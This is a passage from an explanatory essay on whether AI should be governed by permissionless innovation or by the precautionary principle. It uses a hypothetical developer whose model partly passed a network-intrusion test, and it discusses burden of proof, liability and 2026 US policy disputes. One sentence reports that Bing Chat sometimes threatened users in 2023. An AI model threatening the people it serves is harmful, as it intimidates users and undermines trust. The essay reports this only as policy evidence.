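# Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle as defaults for governing AI

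## What a default rule decides

Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are rival rules for governing a technology whose dangers nobody has yet established. Under permissionless innovation, developers may experiment with new technologies and sell them unless someone shows serious harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established the harm. In its weak form, uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection. The strong form requires an activity to stop until its proponent shows that it is safe. Permissionless innovation took hold in debates about the internet, and the precautionary principle took hold in environmental law. People now invoke both in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

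Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are default rules, meaning they apply while the evidence about a technology is inconclusive. Once the evidence is clear, they lead to much the same answer, since advocates of either would take a proven poison off the shelves and allow a product that has turned out to be harmless. They disagree about what to do before then, and for AI that period may be very long. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring before American regulators, cites as one difficulty that AI capabilities advance faster than the available evidence of their impacts. A regulator who waits for thorough studies of one model may well find that its successor is already on sale.

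The question is pressing in late 2026 because it is unclear which default American developers work under. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, which build such models, renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own pauses in testing and release, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

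Suppose a developer is ready to release a new general-purpose model. Its safety test results are reassuring except on one test, which checked whether the model could break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The model completed most of the steps but not the last ones, and the testers cannot tell whether it would have finished with more time or better tools. May the developer release the model?

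### Four settings

Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", pictures the choice of default as a point between a red light and a green one in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front. The picture is handy, but it runs together at least four choices that lawmakers can make separately:

- Permission to start: who may go ahead without asking anyone?
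- Burden of proof: who must produce the evidence?
- Standard of proof: how strong must the evidence be?
- Outcome of silence: what happens if no adequate evidence arrives?

These settings can change separately, as they did in American drug law. From 1938, companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe before they marketed it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. In 1962, according to the FDA, Congress kept the duty to submit evidence but changed the other settings. In addition to evidence of safety, manufacturers now needed substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and they could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

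A statute's rule for missing information can matter more than anything else in it. According to the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (2016), when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacked the information to judge a new substance under the old American law on chemicals, it typically dropped the substance from review and manufacture could start. In 2016 Congress required the agency to make a finding on every new chemical and let it restrict one for lack of information alone. Companies still did not have to submit any particular test results, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). But missing results could now lead to restrictions, whereas before they had typically let manufacture go ahead.

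The burden of proof is usefully defined as the duty to produce the evidence, and it falls on whoever loses if none appears. Legislators can place that duty on a company in one clause and lift most of it in another by adding a deadline. A company that loses doesn't necessarily face a ban. EPA expected to settle many of its orders with companies by consent, after which they could begin manufacture quickly under limits on production, use and disposal. By September 2016, the agency had provisionally decided on an order in 199 cases. Missing information was the ground in 12 of them, so it had not suddenly become the usual one.

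The usual reason for placing the burden on AI developers is that they hold the relevant information. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers can identify adequate safety practices more efficiently than regulators because they know far more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a similar argument from Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when the International Court of Justice declined to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, the party threatening it may hold most of the relevant facts.

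In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. An outsider with the burden of proof would have had little evidence to use.

Thierer argues that the burden of proof should fall on critics, who must demonstrate a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, because otherwise innovators would have to disprove every harm anyone can imagine. This is a good objection to a very high standard of proof, but a weaker one to placing the burden on developers at all, since several proposals would require less than certainty from them. A safety case, as *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it, is a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant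 harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use the method. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers to show that they understand how their systems work and that their safeguards keep certain risks below acceptable levels.

People who want to restrict something must meet a separate standard, which can be low. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that, in a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body let governments rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it was qualified and respected. For AI, many people want the standard to be high. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would add no new rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. They reply that a high bar for regulation also blocks the rules that would produce the missing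 evidence. This argument is strong for disclosure and incident reporting but much weaker for a ban on release, which would itself cut off the evidence that comes from use.

### Control before harm and after it

The controls discussed so far are ex ante, meaning they apply before an activity starts. Permissionless innovation differs from having no law because it keeps ex post remedies, which apply after harm has occurred. Thierer lists lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection among these remedies, and considers them generally superior to prior restraints.

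Some activities are better controlled by regulation and others by liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell named four considerations for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run.

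These considerations support different defaults for the developer with the inconclusive test. The developer probably knows its model better than any agency does, which is a reason to let it decide and make it pay for mistakes. (*Safety cases for frontier AI* uses the same fact to argue for a burden on developers before release, so the fact alone cannot settle much.) But a large enough attack could cost more than the company owns, and victims of an anonymous intruder may never learn which model he used. Both possibilities weaken the threat of a lawsuit and favour control in advance.

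Control in advance also misses some harms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, so somebody still has to work out compensation. Shavell found in a formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. If that is right, both defaults need the courts but differ in how much they leave to them.

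### Two errors, and the odds

While the evidence is inconclusive, a regulator can err by restricting something safe or by permitting something harmful. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but with the evidence fixed, making one rarer usually makes the other more common.

If the odds and the costs were known, the choice would be arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the loss from holding back a safe one, and count a correct decision as no loss. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of *pH*, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice when

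*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If wrongful permission would do nine times as much harm as wrongful restriction, the developer should release only when the chance of danger is below 10 percent. If it would do 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The value of *B* depends on the restriction. A month's delay for another test does far less harm than a permanent ban, so the same *p* can justify the delay but not the ban.

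Both losses are hard to observe. Thierer stresses that the losses from precaution are mostly unseen because they consist of products that nobody made. Casper and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely predict AI's effects on society in a laboratory, so policymakers who go only by existing evidence will neglect some harms.

The harder problem is estimating *p*. Following Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, economists speak of risk when the odds are known and uncertainty when they are not. A car insurer faces risk because it has records of millions of accidents, but nobody has such records for a new AI model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of danger from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), because there are no past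 data to calibrate the estimate. They conclude that governments should not act on such numbers.

But the lack of odds makes it just as hard to argue that *p* is low enough for release. Even so, the comparison is sometimes still possible. Suppose informed guesses about the developer's model run from 2 to 20 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, every guess falls below it, so the spread doesn't matter. If the threshold is 10 percent, the guesses fall on both sides of it, and the default rule decides the case.

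### One model, many uses, three stages

A general-purpose technology is one that people can use across much of the economy, and that keeps improving and leading to further inventions as they use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Large AI models are similarly broad in use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes how one company builds a model and specialists then apply it to many tasks.

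A single default therefore suits general-purpose models poorly. A rule for insulin pumps covers one kind of patient and roughly one pair of error costs, but a rule for a general-purpose model covers homework help, hospital work and burglary, each with its own *B* and *H*. If lawmakers write the rule to guard against burglary, they also restrict students, while a rule written for the typical user gives burglars access to the model too.

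Chemical regulators face a mild version of the problem. Since 2016, EPA has had to consider the uses of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee as well as the uses its maker intends, and in 43 of those 199 cases it issued an order based on the foreseen uses alone. An expert can at least try to list a chemical's foreseeable uses, but nobody could do this for a model that will respond to almost any request in ordinary language.

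Lawmakers could instead regulate each use of a model without regulating the model's developer. According to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, this approach might overburden small firms and slow adoption, and it might miss the largest companies, which have the most influence over how the technology develops.

A default can also differ between training, release and use. A developer trains a model from data on computers it controls, then releases it to outsiders, who use it through an online service or as a downloaded file. Drug law already works by stages, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) describes. Scientists do laboratory and animal research before the FDA is involved, but a company needs the agency's approval to test a drug on people and again to sell it. Lawmakers could likewise let developers train AI models without permission, require approval for release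 and apply ordinary law to use. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a drug kept in a locked freezer, a model with internet access could do damage during its developer's own tests.

### The inconclusive test under each default

The developer's case comes out as follows if the default applies at release.

| Setting | Permissionless innovation | Precaution, weak form | Precaution, strong form |
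| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to start | The developer may release without asking | The developer may release unless an agency steps in | The developer must wait |
| Burden of proof | On whoever wants to stop the release | Left open | On the developer |
| Standard of proof | A compelling case that the model will do serious harm | A credible threat, short of scientific certainty | Evidence that the model is safe |
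| Outcome of silence | The release goes ahead | The agency may still delay or limit the release | The model stays unreleased |

Under permissionless innovation, the developer can release the model this week because an ambiguous test result is not a compelling case against release. The developer doesn't have to tell anyone about the result unless a separate rule requires disclosure. An agency that heard about it would have to run its own tests, on a model it might not have access to. If an intruder later used the model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital could sue. Thierer makes an exception for some grave harms. A critic might argue that this model falls under it, but would have to rely on the evidence already available.

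Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the same result prevents the developer from releasing the model. The developer can repeat the test with more time and better tools, and its case would be stronger if the model clearly failed to break into the network each time. The number of failures needed depends on the standard of proof. If "safe" means that the model could never break into a network, no number of tests can prove that it is safe.

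The weak form leaves the most to judgment. An agency could ask for a three-week delay and a second test, or let the developer begin with a small group of vetted customers. It could also see the result and do nothing, since the weak form rules out only lack of certainty as an excuse for inaction.

The settings also affect whether anyone resolves the doubt. A developer that already has permission has little legal reason to repeat the test, apart from the fear of a lawsuit, because a clearer result might only hurt it. Under the strong form, the developer has good reason to repeat the test, but also some temptation to choose an easy one. Under the weak form, the agency may have to do much of the work, which requires staff and access to the model. The American body that assesses frontier models has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at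 U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

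## Permissionless innovation and its own exception

The practice of permissionless innovation predates the term. In the 1960s AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, and its terms forbade customers to attach any device it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, nevertheless sold the Carterfone, a cradle for an ordinary telephone handset. It passed sound to and from a two-way radio, so that someone in the field could talk to someone on the telephone. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down the ban because the telephone companies had not shown that allowing harmless attachments would endanger the network. Customers could now connect a device without the carrier's permission as long as it did no damage.

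The carriers soon put conditions on this freedom by insisting that their own protective equipment be installed between customers' devices and their lines. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that demand with a registration programme, which required manufacturers to show that a device met published technical standards before people could plug it in. Makers of modems and answering machines no longer needed a competitor's cooperation, but they still had to show in advance that they complied with the standards.

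On the internet, the network's design removed much of the need to ask. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out the end-to-end argument: many functions of a network can work fully only in the computers at its edges, so the middle should mostly just move data. A new service then needs new software at the ends and no change in between. The World Wide Web is the prime example for Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*. Tim Berners-Lee wrote it without asking any central authority, and people who found it interesting downloaded the programs and started using them. (The history may be too neat. Richard Bennett, in ITIF's *Designed for Change* (2009), found a great deal of intelligence in the core of the network. ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.)

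Commercial use of the network, though, was illegal until 1989, according to Thierer (2014) in *Permissionless Innovation*. He quotes a warning to students in a 1982 MIT handbook that sending electronic mail for profit or politics was "both anti-social and illegal".

In Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress told courts not to treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. A site could therefore host users' messages without checking each one first, and delete some without becoming liable for the rest. This freedom differed from Carter's because running a message board already required no licence, and Congress instead removed the threat of lawsuits over users' posts. Advocates of permissionless innovation rely on lawsuits to deal with harm afterwards, so Section 230 went further than their principle requires and removed one of its safeguards, although copyright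 claims and federal criminal law still applied.

The Clinton administration's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce (1997), a policy paper rather than a law, told federal agencies to let the private sector lead, avoid undue restrictions on online trade and keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. In practice, someone could open an online shop without a special internet licence. The same administration still required companies to get a licence to export strong encryption until 2000, when it largely lifted the requirement. Officials made encryption an exception to the default because they regarded it as a matter of national security.

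### Whose permission?

Nobody has established who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation". Thierer wrote in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that he did not coin it and could not find out who did. Some people credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and rear admiral, who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission, but Thierer found no sign that she used the phrase itself. Others credit Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers. CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) names him as the originator, and Manne wrote in a note to *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”* (2014) that he had heard the same on reliable authority.

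Cerf certainly used the phrase early. Farber (2009), in *Internet Pioneers Speak Out on Net Neutrality*, shared a letter of 15 October 2009 to the FCC's chairman, in which Cerf, Reed and three other internet pioneers called themselves advocates for "permissionless innovation". They put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that it was already in use. A few weeks earlier, CircleID's *The Freedom to Innovate Without Permission* (2009) had used similar wording.

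The letter supported regulation in the form of net neutrality, a rule against carriers discriminating between the services they carry. Its signatories had in mind permission from carriers. They wrote that many successful companies had started on the internet without negotiating special arrangements with service providers. *Lessig Makes Plea For Read/Write Internet* (Needle, 2006) reported that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, had earlier compared the network providers with the old AT&T. On this view, Carterfone and net neutrality are alike because in both a government stops a private gatekeeper from refusing permission.

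Geoffrey Manne, a scholar of law and economics, thought this was backward. He argued that nobody complains about needing a landlord's permission to rent a shop, and that a broadband network is somebody's property too. He thought "permissionless innovation" should refer only to innovation without the government's permission. Carriers have favored this meaning. Verizon's *Permissionless innovation on the internet* retells the story of a 1990s internet telephone service whose lawyer advised its founder to ask the FCC for permission to launch without regulation.

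Jari Arkko, who chaired the body that writes the internet's technical standards, had distinguished the possible meanings of permissionless innovation. In a remark quoted in Kende's *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom.fm* (2014), he said that most internet applications needed no permit, no new network and no commercial negotiation. A person can have any one of these freedoms without the others. Suppose a government required the owner of a large AI model to sell access to rivals on equal terms. Cerf's letter would support calling that permissionless innovation, but Manne would call it interference with a contract.

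### Thierer's rule and its neighbours

In the AI debate, the phrase usually has the meaning Thierer gave it in his book, which is close to Manne's. Thierer asks whether the creators of new technologies must seek public officials' approval before they develop and deploy them, and answers that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". It should continue unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and people can address any problems later. The book's second edition came out in 2016, and Thierer repeated the definition almost word for word in 2017.

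The word "will" sets a high standard of proof. Elsewhere in the book Thierer wants clear evidence of actual harm before policymakers restrict a technology.

Thierer often compares the rule to the presumption of innocence, as in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The two sides disagree about whether it is likewise worse to restrict a technology wrongly than to permit one wrongly, so the comparison assumes the answer. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object to the rhetoric more generally. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they complain that some policymakers equate precaution in technology with Luddism. Thierer's book gives them some support, since he groups those who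 want more control together as "technocrats" and describes some fears of new technology as "technopanics", though this loaded language doesn't make the rule wrong.

Thierer treats two other principles as permissionless innovation under different names, although their wording differs from his. The philosopher Max More proposed one of them, the proactionary principle. Thierer quotes its core in his 2022 essay for Technology Liberation Front, which is to protect the freedom to innovate "while thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". This requires forethought, which Thierer's own definition does not mention. A developer with a worrying test result could satisfy Thierer's definition by waiting for a critic to appear, but to satisfy More's it would at least have to think about what the result might mean.

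ITIF bases the innovation principle on the claim that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so government should pave the way for them and build guardrails where necessary. This gives government an active role, and the think tank's recommendations for AI include pilot programmes and help for workers who must change jobs. But someone who thinks that frontier AI is dangerous can accept this claim about most innovations and still argue that it is an exception.

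All of these principles leave some law in place. In 2014, a conference on internet governance in Brazil put "permissionless innovation" in its draft statement, and commenters took it for an attack on copyright and the rule of law. Leslie Daigle, then the Internet Society's chief internet technology officer, answered that the phrase assumes a new service will respect technical standards and local laws. Thierer likewise keeps the courts, product recalls and consumer protection. A recall requires an agency with the power to take a product off the market, so his default depends on a working state.

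Thierer and two co-authors applied the rule to AI in 2017, advising regulators to rely on existing law, wait for insurers and competitors to respond, and widen the immunities that protect intermediaries. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer (2025) contrasted an American "try-first" philosophy with a European "regulate-first" one and asked Congress to block state rules on frontier models. But he now also wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety and security of those models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. One reason he gave was that federal officials have classified intelligence that state officials lack. This fits a little awkwardly with the argument from Hayek and Wildavsky he otherwise relies on, that useful knowledge is scattered and comes from trial and error.

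### The exception

The definition depends heavily on the word "later". In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, Andrew Maynard, who directed a risk and innovation laboratory at Arizona State University, sums up an attitude that the article calls outmoded, which is to innovate as much and as fast as possible and trust that somebody will find a solution if problems arise. In Future of Being Human's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, he asks what could possibly go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI. The attitude he describes is cruder than Thierer's, because Thierer says that courts, agencies and the innovators themselves will deal with the problems. But they can do so only if the damage is repairable and someone can pay for it.

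Thierer accepts that some technologies are too dangerous for permissionless innovation. In the 2022 essay he reserved "the most extreme precautionary controls" for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons already met this test, and that police use of certain profiling algorithms perhaps did too. For these cases he called the precautionary principle the right default.

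The sentence joins six conditions with "or", so read literally, any one of them is enough. But the surrounding passage suggests a stricter test, which would give very different results. Thierer goes on to say that most innovations are not like a hand grenade or a ticking time bomb, which threaten harm that is likely, immediate and grave.

| Possible harm | Conditions it plausibly meets | Strictest controls if one condition is enough | Strictest controls if all must hold |
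| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police keep stopping innocent people because of a profiling algorithm | Highly probable, tangible, immediate | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Driverless cars occasionally kill someone | Tangible, irreversible, threatening to life | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Autonomous weapons kill civilians on a large scale | Arguably all six | Allowed | Arguably allowed |
| An AI model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe | Catastrophic, threatening to life | Allowed | Ruled out |

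If meeting one condition is enough, the exception covers much of what the rule would otherwise permit. Cars and ladders threaten life and limb, and many trivial harms are tangible. Small harms, such as those from a leaked diary, can also be irreversible, since a harm of any size is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. Thierer could answer that "only" means that meeting a condition allows strict controls to be considered but does not justify imposing them. But he treats the question of autonomous weapons as settled once they meet the test, so he seems to think that meeting it is also sufficient to justify strict controls.

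If all six must hold, his own examples are hard to justify. Wrongful police stops are bad, but not catastrophic in the sense of harm so large that ordinary compensation and recovery fail. He also defends limits on civilian nuclear and chemical technologies because these technologies could be gravely dangerous if misused, which is a much weaker claim than that disaster is highly probable.

Requiring all six also conflicts with the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer asks of critics. If a catastrophe would do 99 times as much harm as wrongful restriction, the threshold for release is 1 percent, as before, so the 2 percent chance in the last row of the table favours restriction. If it would do only nine times as much, the threshold is 10 percent and the same 2 percent favours release. A requirement of high probability doesn't account for this difference. Neither does a rule that any possible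 catastrophe justifies restriction, because it would apply even to a chance of one in a billion.

A more serious defect of requiring high probability is that the exception would apply only when it was no longer needed. Once a critic can prove that a harm is highly probable and immediate, the evidence is no longer inconclusive, so the choice of default hardly matters.

Perhaps Thierer meant a list of factors to weigh, as judges often do, with no single one decisive. His sentence opens with "Generally speaking", which would fit that reading, as would his examples. A small chance of harm could then justify strict control if the harm were enormous but not if it were modest. But officials would have to do the weighing, and the rule was attractive in large part because it limited their discretion. Thierer conceded in 2017 that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm, so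 different officials could weigh the same factors very differently.

Some opponents of precaution use a simpler test. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in an article from the University at Buffalo (2019), accepts precaution for environmental damage because it is hard or impossible to reverse, but rejects it for most new technologies because he thinks their harms are not hard to reverse. This test avoids the puzzle about "or", but it would not cover a catastrophe from which a country eventually recovered.

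Thierer wrote the exception for the most extreme controls, so it doesn't establish when a government can ask for milder measures, such as a second test or a three-week delay. Whether frontier AI meets the exception is a separate question.

### The advocates in 2026

In 2026 advocates of permissionless innovation argued with an administration they had expected to be on their side. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, and the administration then backed away from the remark. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would probably add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition.

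On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The policy writer Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check which of its users were American. Ball complained that there was no text to analyse and no policy to criticise.

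Two days after the order, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation of technology, responded in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason. They predicted that companies would hold back new models if officials could withdraw one at any time for undisclosed reasons. Chilson soon cited the essay in testimony for a House hearing. In July, Londoño (2026) wrote in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that this approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI".

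The order resembled a recall more than a licence, since customers were already using the models, and Thierer accepts recalls as a remedy. He and Chilson objected chiefly that officials had acted in secret and without a standard that developers could have read beforehand. They asked Congress for a statute on the safety of frontier models, with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilians in charge, and repeated their opposition to licensing before release. That leaves open what such a statute would require developers to do before release. A duty to test and report, for example, would already be a step away from "innovation allowed".

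Chilson and Thierer also objected that the administration was increasingly treating AI like a weapon. Thierer's own exception is clearest for weapons. If officials can classify a model as a weapon based on secret evidence, they can extend the exception as far as they like.

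## The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Thierer would apply the precautionary principle to the gravest cases, but scholars have counted at least 20 definitions of it. Depending on the definition, the developer with the inconclusive test could release its model next week or might never be able to release it.

The idea entered law in West Germany, where environmental policy in the 1970s rested on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. Officials faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea but could rarely prove which chimney had damaged which forest. A 1974 federal statute therefore required operators of large industrial plants to take precautions against harming the environment, above all by fitting state-of-the-art emission controls. The plants kept running, but operators had to take these precautions even without proof that their own plant was doing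 harm.

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the principle has the same three parts. A harm condition specifies the damage that matters, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of that damage is required, and a remedy specifies what to do when an activity meets both conditions.

| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German *Vorsorgeprinzip* (statute of 1974) | Harmful effects on the environment | No proof of damage from the particular plant | State-of-the-art emission controls |
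| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing cost-effective measures because of the uncertainty |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
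| European Commission's Communication (2000) | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review, after a look at costs and benefits |

Governments agreed on Principle 15 at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, and it has become the standard weak form of the precautionary principle. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, the measures must be cost-effective, and states need only act "according to their capabilities". It does not assign the burden of proof to anyone in particular.

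The Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists after a meeting in Wisconsin, dropped these limits and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. It did not specify how strong the proof must be, or whether the activity must stop in the meantime. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, is stricter on the second point: where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of the American branch of Friends of the Earth, wanted to bar risky activities until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur. Read literally, this requires complete certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts use.

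The Commission's Communication falls between Rio and Wingspread. Under it, officials may act on uncertain evidence, but they need a scientific evaluation first. They should also treat similar cases alike and revise their measures as the evidence improves. The Commission accepted that producers bear the burden of proof where the law already requires approval before sale, as it does for drugs and pesticides. It left the burden for other products to be decided case by case.

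### Every option carries a risk

The best-known objection to the strong form is that it forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and later in his book *Laws of Fear*. He doesn't object to the weak form, only to the view that governments must regulate whenever health, safety or the environment might be at risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. (He quotes the Wingspread Statement as an example but leaves out the word "fully", which makes its wording seem less careful than it was.) To avoid absurdity, he adds that the risk must be scientifically plausible. But he argues that because regulation creates plausible risks too, the principle rules out regulating, not regulating and every course in between.

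One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year, so the strong form seems to require the proposed limit of 10. But the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year. The Environmental Protection Agency was concerned that the cost would drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination, and spending on that scale may also kill people by making them poorer. The lowest estimate Sunstein cites is one death for every $7 million spent, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year. He doesn't vouch for this figure, and another he cites, one death for every $50 million, would mean only four. But the evidence about arsenic is speculative too, so anyone who acts on it can hardly dismiss the evidence about poverty for being speculative.

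A restriction can also deprive people of a benefit. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps useful ones from patients. An AI model that can break into networks may help the people who defend them, so a hospital could suffer an attack either because the developer released the model or because it delayed the release.

Many people nevertheless think the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attributes this largely to psychology. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, and they attend to whichever danger comes most easily to mind. When they consider only one risk, the principle seems to give an answer.

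The objection weakens the usual defence of precautionary laws more than the laws themselves. A statute that forbids selling new drugs before approval doesn't cause paralysis, because the company can wait while officials review its application. Lawmakers have chosen which risk to control, and they can defend that choice by comparing the harm from bad drugs with the harm from late ones. Because delaying a drug also carries plausible risks, they can't defend it by arguing that every plausible risk should be avoided.

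### A precaution that passes its own test

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes a dilemma for defenders of the principle. Critics call the weak form trivial, since no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form incoherent. Most defenders have tried to rescue the strong form, but Steel thinks several of their attempts fail.

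Some would ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold. This doesn't help if the evidence for the precaution's side effects also meets the threshold, as it may in the arsenic case. Others would judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it, so that giving a surgical patient antibiotics counts as precautionary even if overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving the bacteria out of the decision. Others appeal to the common view that it is worse to do harm than to fail to do good. But a government acts when it regulates, so if people die because of a regulation, the government has done harm.

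Steel's own answer is proportionality, which combines two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it when regulators apply the principle to the precaution itself. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how Steel applies proportionality to climate change. He counts it as a potential catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He doesn't consider an effective carbon tax catastrophic, though it might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. A rule against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

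If regulators applied such a rule to the developer with the inconclusive test, a three-week delay for a second test would pass, because it is hard to think of a catastrophe the delay would plausibly cause. A permanent worldwide ban on frontier models might fail, because opponents could argue that it would deprive the world of a treatment in the next pandemic or leave the technology to whichever state ignored the ban. If those dangers are as plausible as the ones the ban is meant to prevent, the rule forbids both imposing the ban and not imposing it, and regulators must find a milder remedy or demand better evidence on both sides.

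This concedes much of what Sunstein wanted, since he had urged regulators to take a wide view of the risks and the consistency test requires them to. But Manson complains that Steel doesn't make clear what a catastrophe is or explain how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. He also suspects Steel of counting the same danger two or three times, because precaution would influence how scientists judge the evidence, which rule governments choose and how regulators apply it. Detailed rules about evidence could limit the double counting, but an official who is free to define "catastrophe" can justify almost any precaution.

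The weak form is less trivial than it looks, because repeated demands for one more study can delay action as long as a demand for full certainty would, even though hardly anyone claims to be waiting for certainty. Steel wants governments to avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. He thinks relying only on cost-benefit analysis is such a rule, because it allows a precaution only if someone can show that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. The same objection would apply to Thierer's demand that critics demonstrate a risk with a cost-benefit analysis.

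The weak form is defensible, as is a rule against catastrophe whose remedies pass the consistency test. A burden of proof on developers can also be defensible if they could meet the standard and lawmakers have weighed the downsides of delay. Blackwelder's version fails because no amount of testing could meet its standard. A duty to regulate every possible risk fails for the reason Sunstein gave, and he later proposed narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm.

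### Counting both errors

The innovation principle also has weak and strong forms. Since 2013, a group of European industrial companies has asked the EU's institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. Critics saw this as an attempt to neutralise precaution. In 2025 the economist Kim Kaivanto argued that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. On his reading, the weak precautionary principle requires regulators to consider the consequences of wrongly permitting something, while the weak innovation principle requires them to consider those of wrongly restricting it, and regulators can do both.

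His model adds a test to the earlier arithmetic of *p* (the chance of harm), *H* (the loss from wrongful permission) and *B* (the loss from wrongful restriction). The test gives each product a score. Harmful products tend to score higher, but the scores of safe and harmful products overlap, so regulators need a cutoff above which they will restrict. They minimise the expected loss by placing it at the score that is *R* times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a safe one, where

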